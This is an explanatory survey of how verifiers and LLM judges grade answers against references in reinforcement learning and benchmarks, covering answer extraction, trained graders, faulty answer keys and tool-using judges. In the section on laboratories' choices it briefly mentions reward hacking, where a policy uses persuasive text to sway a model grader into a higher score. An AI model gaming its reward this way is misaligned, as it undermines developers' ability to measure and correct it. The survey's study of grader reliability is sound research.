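When a question has one known answer, a developer can ask the judge to decide only whether the response's final answer is equivalent to the reference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has greatly improved language models at mathematics, often depends on that decision. A grader compares the policy's final answer with the reference, and the policy usually receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The grader normally ignores the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right answer by luck receives the full reward.

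The grader can be a set of rules, a small model trained for the purpose, or a large general model with a prompt. Papers often call all three "verifiers".

### Extract, normalise, compare

Suppose the question is "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" and the reference is 0.5. One response ends with 1/2 and another with 50%. Both are correct, but a program that compares the text character by character would reject both.

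Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, define the task in a way that avoids this. For a question x, a response y and a reference r, the verdict is:

E(x, y, r) = ψ( ε(x, y), r )

Here ε extracts the final answer from the response, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. In practice this takes three steps.

1. The grader collects every candidate answer in the response and keeps the one that best fits the question. If the response reads "One of the 2 outcomes is heads, so the probability is 1/2", it has to pick 1/2 over 1 and 2. Long reasoning makes this harder, because a policy may state an answer and later abandon it.
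2. It converts both answers to a standard form. For mathematics, this means repairing small syntax errors, using one notation, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. Both 1/2 and 50% become 0.5.
3. It compares the results. Mathematical expressions have to be identical by this stage, while answers in ordinary language only have to be similar enough in meaning.

Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, uses code to perform these steps on mathematical answers. A language model used as a grader reads the question, the reference and all or part of the response, then gives a verdict without running the steps separately.

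An answer can have the same value as the reference and still be wrong. If the question is "Simplify 2/4", a response of "2/4" equals the reference, 1/2, but doesn't do the task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CompassVerifier* that language models and software tools tend to accept such answers. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which the reference lists several acceptable answers and the grader wrongly demands all of them. A grader therefore needs to see the question. Otherwise it can't tell whether 0.5 is a correct proportion or a percentage that is wrong by a factor of 100.

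### Where rules lose correct answers

Rules work best on short answers in a predictable form, which many questions don't have. Among the exam questions that Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected for *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of the college questions from many subjects.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct answers rule-based grading misses. They had 36 open models answer questions from 15 benchmarks and prompted each model to end with its answer after the words "Final answer:". Search patterns then extracted the answer. The rules required an exact match with the reference for multiple choice, measured word overlap (ROUGE) for questions about a passage, and used Math-Verify for mathematics.

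The first problem was that models didn't follow the format. On mathematics, the patterns found no answer in over 60% of responses from Llama 3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen3 32B. Larger models generally formatted their answers better, so Llama's failure rate is surprising. Some failures may come from the 2,048-token response limit, since a response cut off early has no final line to extract.

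Second, the rules rejected correct answers even after extracting them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three models lost because of the rules.

| Model | Task | Total loss | Lost in extraction | Lost in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

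Gemma 3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on passage questions, but models often failed the overlap test because they wrote more than the reference contained. Gemma lost no points on multiple choice. Such uneven errors can distort a ranking. Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places out of 36 on multiple choice because of the rules.

Rules can also have high accuracy and still reject many correct answers. On the AIME 2025 problems, the rules gave the right verdict 91.6% of the time. Several weak graders that seem to have rejected almost everything scored about 85%, which suggests that only about 15% of the answers were correct. If the rules' errors were all false negatives, the rules rejected more than half of those correct answers.

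Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a 210-million-parameter encoder, a type of model that classifies text rather than writing it. They trained it on about a million examples, each consisting of a question, a response, a reference and a label. The table compares its accuracy with that of the rules and of Qwen3 models that gave a verdict without reasoning first.

| Benchmark | Rules | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B, trained to grade | Qwen3 14B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
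|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1% | 50.2% | 94.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 68.0% | 65.9% | 82.0% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| SQuAD v2 (passages) | 72.3% | 62.7% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| DROP (passages) | 77.0% | 69.3% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 58.7% | 90.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 91.6% | 82.7% | 86.3% | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The encoder roughly matched Qwen3 14B, a model almost 70 times its size, and takes only about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. However, another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, produced the labels for both training and testing. People agreed with 97.5% of a sample of those labels, but the encoder may still have learned patterns specific to Nemotron's labeling, which would give it an advantage over Qwen3 14B, which was not trained on them. The comparison with the rules is much more reliable,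 because such an advantage couldn't explain gaps of 10 or 20 points.

### Models trained to match answers

In 2025, three groups released small language models trained to grade an answer by comparing it with a reference. The models differ mainly in where their training labels came from.

Chen and colleagues trained xVerify on about 43,000 examples, taken from the responses of 15 models to 17 sets of questions. GPT-4o labelled every example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and any example on which the two labels differed. To teach xVerify that one answer can take many forms, the researchers added equivalent versions of mathematical answers, renumbered the options in multiple-choice questions and reworded the responses' closing sentences. On a separate test set that people had labelled in full, the smallest version of xVerify, with 0.5 billion parameters, was 96.9% accurate.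 GPT-4o scored 96.4%, and Math-Verify scored 86.7% on the mathematics questions alone.

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader without human labels. They first trained a policy with reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-72B to grade its responses, and saved the 160,000 verdicts. They then trained the smaller model to reproduce those verdicts. Because the responses came from a policy in training, they included the kinds of messy formatting that occur in practice.

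To justify relying on Qwen2.5-72B, they compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each accepted the same number of answers but chose them at random. If both graders reject 80% of answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.86 would mean that they agree about 96% of the time. Su and colleagues found kappas above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for other subjects, which is strong agreement but doesn't prove that the verdicts are accurate.

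Their grader can also give rewards between 0 and 1. The policy then receives the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so a borderline match might earn 0.6. Policies trained with this grader did better than policies trained with a rule, but the rule was crude. It checked whether the reference text appeared in the response, which, taken literally, would accept 15 when the reference is 5.

Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on difficult cases. They started with 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which three small Qwen models agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest using several prompts. They used the cases where its verdicts agreed as training data, and people labelled many of the others for a test set called VerifierBench. The training data also included equivalent formulas and examples modelled on mistakes that experts had found in 5,000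 existing labels. These two additions raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version from 84.0% to 87.5%.

CompassVerifier's largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 90.8% on VerifierBench, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 70.7% for Qwen3-32B. Its scores ranged from 84.1% in mathematics to 95.1% in general knowledge. The general-purpose models had to give a verdict without first working through the comparison, which may have put them at a disadvantage. VerifierBench also comes from the same process as CompassVerifier's training data, so an independent test is more informative.

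### VerifyBench

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well graders judge whether a response matches a reference answer. It has 1,000 questions from 41 sources, divided equally among four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people labelled each response. The grader sees one response at a time with the reference, so guessing scores 50%.

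VerifyBench-Hard has 1,000 responses on which strong graders disagreed. Yan and colleagues ran five language models as graders on about 1.45 million responses and kept those on which the graders split three to two. People then labelled a sample. Of the final 1,000 responses, 709 are wrong, so a grader that rejects everything would score 70.9%.

| Grader | Type | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
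| Reject everything | None | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | Rules | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| xVerify 0.5B | Trained | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| xVerify 8B | Trained | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B grader | Trained | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | Trained | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 95.8% | 71.8% |
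| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 95.9% | 87.9% |

Good general models can match answers in ordinary cases without special training. Qwen3-32B beat CompassVerifier, although CompassVerifier had won on VerifierBench, and the smallest version of xVerify scored well below the 96.9% it achieved on its developers' own test. Training still helps when the grader has to be small and fast. xVerify, with half a billion parameters, beat Llama 3.1 8B by more than nine points. However, trained graders can be inflexible. Liu and colleagues found that xVerify and the grader from Su and colleagues failed to follow instructions when the prompt differed from the one used in training.

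On the hard version, GPT-4o's 72.6% is barely better than the score from rejecting every answer, and Math-Verify probably does well partly because it rejects so many. The cases were chosen using disagreements among five graders, including Qwen3-32B, so those graders' low scores are partly a result of the selection, as with the hard pairs in CodeJudgeBench. The results for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and CompassVerifier show that graders can resolve most of these disagreements.

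When Yan and colleagues repeated the main test without the references, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 95.8% to 78.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 94.0% to 75.8%. These drops are much larger than most of the gains from references on open-ended tasks, which makes sense because the reference here almost completely determines whether an answer is correct.

The remaining mistakes cluster in certain types of answer. GPT-4o was right on 94.8% of numerical answers, but on only 87.1% of those with several values. Graders often rejected a correct set of values because it was in a different order from the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on equations was only 78.1%, partly because graders rejected expressions that looked different from the reference without checking whether they simplified to the same thing. These errors also matter for training, because in a small experiment the graders that did well on VerifyBench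 led to better policies.

### Lenient and strict graders

Two graders with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 100 verdicts from each of three judges that graded school word problems with access to the reference answer.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives |
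|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. The grading prompt listed "10", "10.00", "$10" and "$10.00" as equivalent, but it gave no guidance on cases such as an answer of 90 minutes when the reference is 1.5 hours, or an answer that leaves out the unit entirely. In such unclear cases, Gemma seems to have marked the policy's answer correct and GPT-4o to have marked it wrong. A clearer rule about units might therefore fix more errors than a better model would.

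If the percentages are shares of all 100 verdicts, Gemma would overstate a policy's accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4o would understate it by 10, so the same policy could score 25 points higher under Gemma than under GPT-4o. Goldie and colleagues found that the judges still ranked policies in the same order, so comparing policies is fairly safe if the same judge grades them all. They chose Gemini 1.5 Pro for these problems. With only 100 verdicts, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

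A grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of question. On factual questions that require combining several sources, Gemma had only 4% false positives and 1% false negatives. A developer who tested it only on those questions would have had little warning that it was lenient on word problems.

### What laboratories chose

Laboratories that released reasoning models in 2025 chose different kinds of grader. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepSeek used rule-based grading to train DeepSeek-R1 in order to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task. A policy has more ways to do this when the grader is a language model, because persuasive text can influence the grader's verdict. ByteDance instead used a model as the grader for Seed1.5-Thinking to get more precise rewards.

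Moonshot AI also trained a grader for its model Kimi k1.5. Su and colleagues report that Moonshot used about 800,000 examples for mathematics alone, five times as many as they used for mathematics and other subjects combined. They cite Kimi k1.5 as evidence that a grader benefits from writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict, even when it has the reference answer, but they question how much reasoning it needs just to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

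Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help graders very little in routine cases. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one set of answers but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on a more varied one. It also raised the cost of grading the first set from about $13 to $20. Reasoning looks more useful for disputed cases. On VerifyBench-Hard, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 86.6%, compared with 79.7% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't.

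Strict rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a developer could accept whatever the rules accept and send only the rejected answers to a language model. This would recover many of the correct answers that the rules rejected and use less compute than having the model grade every answer, but the policy would also be rewarded for any wrong answers the model accepted.

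## What happens when the reference is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

One public set of trivia questions gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, although Columbus is now larger. A judge that follows this reference rejects Columbus and accepts Cleveland. A judge can also be wrong when the reference is right. If a country has elected a new president since the judge's training data ended, a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference rejects the new president's name.

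No single instruction prevents both errors. If a developer tells the judge to trust the reference, it gets the election right but makes the Ohio mistake every time. Telling it to use its own knowledge does the reverse. Which instruction works better overall depends on whether the reference or the judge is right more often. If 95% of the references are right, a judge that always substitutes its own answer does better only if it answers more than 95% of the questions correctly. If the judge writes the reference itself, the two no longer disagree, but responses are then graded against any mistakes the judge made.

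### Replacing references with false ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave judges false references to find out how often the judges would override them. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

The false references came in two main kinds. For a random swap, the researchers took another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so that the University of California had 126 campuses instead of 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference. This gives four pairings for every question:

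| Reference | Answer | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes (original) | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes (original) | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Volcanoes | Incorrect |
| Glaciers (swapped) | Glaciers | Correct |

Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference, even when the reference was false. Their main measure is the difference between accuracy on the first two rows and accuracy on the last two:

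gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A gap near zero means the judge follows false references about as reliably as true ones. The table shows results for all 13 judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns split the swapped-reference accuracy by pairing.

| Judge | Original | Swapped | Gap | Accepts the answer that matches the false reference | Rejects the true answer |
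|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 41.1 | 25.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 18.3% | 91.2% |
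| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0 | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 49.3 | 23.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 30.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% by rejecting most answers rather than by guessing. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the false reference and 85.5% of the true ones, and a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. It seems to have accepted an answer only when it was true and agreed with the reference. Qwen2.5-72B relied more on its own knowledge and accepted 77% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them. The small reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted most answers of both kinds.

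### Do more capable judges follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem. Their results support this when capability is measured by model size. On SciQ, the gap for Qwen2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion, perhaps because the larger models knew more science and were more willing to contradict a false reference.

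But the conclusion doesn't fit the study's strongest judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in each of the eight combinations of question set and swap type. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did much better than the ordinary version. Its gap was 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version, and 7.2 on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9. The two versions are the same size, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5, which differ in many ways. Reasoning helped the 4-billion-parameter model much less on SciQ, where the gap was 40.0 points with reasoning and 44.3 without. A judge therefore seems to need both size and training in reasoning to follow references reliably. We expect frontier judges newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, to do about as well, though the study didn't test any.

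However, a judge that follows false references isn't necessarily a good judge. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the false answers that matched a false reference and rejected 91.8% of the true answers. If the false reference had come from a mistake in a dataset, all of those verdicts would have been wrong. The features that make GPT-5 reliable when the reference is correct also make it repeat the reference's errors.

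Real errors in answer keys are also usually more believable than "126 campuses", so the plausible swaps probably better reflect what happens in practice. With plausible swaps, 11 of the 13 judges had gaps of less than six points on NQ-Open. GPT-4o's gap was 13.0 points there and 22.0 on SciQ. So even the older judges usually followed a false reference if it looked reasonable. This suggests that most wrong keys will go unnoticed unless someone checks them separately.

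### Why judges override a reference

A judge might ignore a false reference because it misunderstood the task. To test this, Lee and colleagues found questions that each judge had answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the original reference was "separationism". On NQ-Open, the gap in these cases was close to zero for all the judges, so the judges could evidently follow a swapped reference when they agreed with it.

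Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges override references that conflict with their beliefs. But in these cases the original reference was the one that conflicted with the judge's answer, and the judges followed it about as well as they followed the swapped one. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge override a reference. The judge may also need to be confident in its own answer or find the reference absurd.

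Two other results fit this explanation. Swapping in a famous person, such as Elizabeth II or Dwayne Johnson, produced larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one. A judge knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he didn't play the Elephant Man, but may know nothing about an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was smallest for facts that change quickly, where the judges' own knowledge was most likely to be out of date. This is encouraging for developers who keep their references current, because judges deferred to the reference most on these questions.

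### Prompts that tell the judge what to trust

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The first told it to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge. The second gave it examples of correct grading with swapped references. The third asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, and the fourth took a majority vote over several chains of thought. The table shows the resulting gaps, in percentage points, on two of the four question sets.

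| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Chain of thought with voting | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped on every question set but left large gaps with random swaps. Chain of thought narrowed the gap for plausible swaps and widened it for random ones on every set except PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which chain of thought had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge in all of them. In one, the reference and the answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o identified the reference as incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right name,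 and rejected the answer.

That reasoning is hard to fault factually, and a developer would want it if the key really contained such a mistake. It counts as an error only because the experiment defines the reference as correct. These tests also used only GPT-4o, so they don't show that prompts would fail to help a stronger judge. The reasoning models already had much smaller gaps on most tests with the original prompt.

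### References that leave out correct answers

A true reference can still cause mistakes, because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. One reference gives Moonee Ponds as the home of the comic character Dame Edna Everage. The answer "Melbourne" is less precise but also correct, since Moonee Ponds is a suburb of Melbourne. Another reference names only where a river ends, although the question also asks where it begins.

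*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 624 short factual answers with those of people who had checked the facts. The judge saw only the question, the answer and a list of references. It accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

An answer that matches a correct reference is nearly always right, but one that doesn't match may be wrong, less precise than the reference, more recent, or a valid answer that the reference list omits. Feng and colleagues therefore propose that a judge should trust a match and otherwise check the answer against independent facts.

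Their grader, FactForm, applies this rule. A language model writes Wikipedia searches based on the question, and then turns the passages it finds into a short note. It never sees the answer at this stage, so a persuasive mistake can't influence the search. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program converts its choices into a score between 0 and 1:

1. An answer that matches a reference gets 1.
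2. If the answer doesn't match, the note decides. It gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
3. If the note doesn't settle the question and the answer differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge. The answer gets 0.75 if the judge believes it is correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure, and 0 if the judge believes it is wrong.

If the judge finds a false statement about what was asked, the program cuts the score by three-quarters, even if the answer matches a reference. The judge's overall estimate of the answer's correctness then makes up 10% of the final score.

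Retrieved facts helped most when the references had missed a correct answer. The development data included 26 such answers. Judges with only the references gave them average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Feng and colleagues then tested FactForm on 998 new answers and had people check 400 of them. In the table below, the error on correct answers is 1 minus their average score, and the error on wrong answers is their average score. The balanced error is the mean of the two. All the graders used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

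| Grader | Error on correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, references only | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Yes-or-no judge, references and note | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Five-point judge, references only | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Five-point judge, references and note | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Adding the note reduced the balanced error of both ordinary judges. FactForm reduced it further, mainly by rejecting fewer correct answers, although it was more lenient towards wrong answers than the yes-or-no judge with references only (0.073 against 0.027). The note can also be misleading. One question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale. The correct answer was 8, but the retrieved note listed gales as forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the wrong answer, 9, a score of 0.98.

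FactForm's advantage disappears when the references are good. On an earlier set of answers, matching against the references had a lower error than FactForm (0.046 against 0.069). FactForm also had no advantage with another judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra. On the answers that every grader scored, its balanced error was 0.071, compared with about 0.05 for the reference-only judges, though this difference could be due to chance. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer, so it's best suited to questions with many possible answers or old references.

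The rule also helps less when the reference is false. The answer "Columbus" doesn't match the outdated reference, so the judge consults the note, which supports the answer. But "Cleveland" does match, so it gets full marks unless the judge detects the error. The same would be true of answers that match the false references in the swapping experiments, so trusting matches is sensible only if false references are rare.

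### How common are wrong answer keys?

Wrong references can be very common, even when experts write them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Some of the errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers, so 42% is best read as an upper limit on the share of wrong answers in the old key.

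Most answer keys are probably much better than this, since few questions take an expert hours or days to solve. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets. It also reports that wrong keys limit scores on ArabicMMLU, an exam benchmark, to about 96%. Translated benchmarks are especially at risk, because translating a question can change its correct answer.

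Programs and language models also introduce errors when they help to write the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes several in a set of medical calculations. In one, GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin when extracting a value from a patient's notes. In another, the code for a coma score counted one component twice. There was also a question that called for a sodium correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. It has no right answer, so the researchers suggest changing the reference to "not available" and rewarding models that decline to answer. Faulty unit tests cause similar problems for code.

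### What a 5% error rate does to a score

Suppose an answer key covers 1,000 questions and 50 of its answers are wrong. A policy that answers every question correctly will disagree with the key 50 times, so a judge that follows the key will give it a score of 95%.

For a less accurate policy, let a be the share of questions it answers correctly, e the share of wrong answers in the key, and m the probability that a wrong answer from the policy matches a wrong answer in the key. If the errors are independent:

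measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em

The first term covers correct answers to questions with a correct key. The second covers wrong answers that receive credit because the key is wrong in the same way. If m is 20%, the results with a 5% error rate are:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Answers rejected | Correct answers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.6% | 144 | 45 (31%) |
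| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 49 (71%) |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 50 (100%) |

As the policy improves, errors in the key account for a growing share of its apparent mistakes. At 98% true accuracy, more than two-thirds of the policy's rejected answers are correct. A score above 95% would also be suspicious, because the policy could reach it only by repeating some of the key's errors, perhaps after seeing the key in its training data.

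This is why auditors often start with the questions that strong models get wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 medical questions. On most of them, the four leading models had disagreed or all 12 models in the study had failed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, still rejected it on 125 questions. That is 20% of the sample, but the rate for the whole benchmark would be lower because the researchers selected difficult questions. They also flagged ambiguous and outdated questions as well as plainly wrong answers. Doctors hadn't yet reviewed the results.

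Agreement between models isn't enough to show that the answer key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and the key gave another. A model with access to authoritative sources found the key wrong in only 23.8% of the flagged cases it checked. Replacing the key with the majority answer would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed.

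The number of errors found also depends on which model checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had three models check suspicious human preference labels, which are more subjective than answer keys. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38.

Correcting an answer key doesn't always change how models rank. In the medical audit, removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference queries did change the ranking.

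Known errors can also remain in use for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) points out that developers rarely revisit labels after releasing a benchmark, and that others copy those labels into new benchmarks and into training data for reward models. Correcting the original benchmark doesn't correct the copies, so a policy can still receive rewards based on an answer that its developers have withdrawn.

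## Do code execution and web search help a judge that was not trained to use them?

A judge without a reliable reference can still check an answer by running a program or searching the web. The easiest way to set this up is to give an existing language model tools through prompts alone, with no training. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with several ordinary pairwise judges. They measured how often each judge picked the answer labelled as better, with and without tools, where guessing would score 50%.

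### How the prompted system works

The system has three steps and a fallback.

1. A language model reads each answer and fills in a short form. It notes, for example, whether the answer contains facts that a web search could check, whether running code might help, and whether there is arithmetic worth checking. Fixed rules turn these replies into a choice of tools.
2. Each chosen tool runs once per answer. The fact checker, adapted from an earlier system called SAFE, splits the answer into single claims and searches the web for each. The code checker hands the program to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write tests, run them and report a conclusion. The arithmetic checker is the same interpreter with a different prompt, added because the code checker had worked poorly on mathematics in early trials.
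3. A model reads the question, both answers and the tool results, then picks an answer and gives a short reason.

If no tool looks useful for either answer, the system skips the second and third steps and the ordinary judge decides with its usual prompt. If a tool looks useful for only one answer, the system chooses at random between running those steps and using the ordinary judge.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a similar design, in which a prompted model called a router chooses between a factuality checker and a checker that writes Python scripts for constraints such as length. The factuality checker examines only the claims on which the two answers differ, which saves searches.

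Findeis and colleagues compared several ordinary judges. The simplest prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4o to select the better text. The Arena-Hard judge, which first answers the question itself, also ran on GPT-4o. To save money, the researchers reused the same runs of the three steps for different ordinary judges and changed only the fallback, which decided at most 2.2% of the pairs on their three main datasets. "Arena-Hard with tools" therefore almost never uses the Arena-Hard prompt and is nearly the same system as "simple GPT-4o with tools".

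| Task | Pairs | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 100 | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | 100 | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | 310 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | 310 | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | 483 | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
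| RewardMATH | 483 | GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

### Long factual answers

For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions. The researchers then planted one to three false names, numbers or dates in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer states that the tower has nine storeys, while the other correctly states that it has eight.

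Tools raised the simple GPT-4o judge's score by 18 points. But the Arena-Hard prompt raised the same model's score by 15 points without tools, and adding tools to that prompt raised it only two more. With 100 pairs, two points is two pairs, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o may have already learned many of these facts and needed only to write them down before comparing. Search would presumably help more with facts the model had never learned, though the study doesn't test these separately.

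The system with tools also agreed with the labels slightly more often than three human annotators, who averaged 77%, excluding the 18% of cases they called a tie.

Unfortunately, the final step uses a plain prompt. A version that wrote its own answer and then read the tool results might have combined both gains.

### Programming

The way the researchers built the pairs inflates the programming results, which look the most impressive. Each correct program came from the dataset, APPS, while each wrong one came from GPT-4, which the researchers sampled until it failed. The two programs in a pair could therefore differ in style as well as correctness.

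A judge that couldn't tell working code from broken code, and had no preference for either style, would score about 50%. The ordinary judges scored between 26% and 42%, so they were biased towards the wrong program. Findeis and colleagues suggest that models from the GPT family preferred GPT-4's writing.

Losing its preference for GPT-4's style would by itself raise GPT-3.5-Turbo from 31% to 50%, so as many as 19 points of its 40-point gain may have nothing to do with finding bugs. The final score of 71% is harder to explain this way, because any remaining preference would have lowered it. Running the code evidently helped the judge identify which program worked. It is unclear how much this would help on pairs without the style bias, such as those in JudgeBench.

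### Arithmetic

On the arithmetic test, the systems with tools agreed with the labels only about 56% of the time. The Arena-Hard judge without tools agreed with them more often than any of these systems, so adding tools to it made its verdicts worse.

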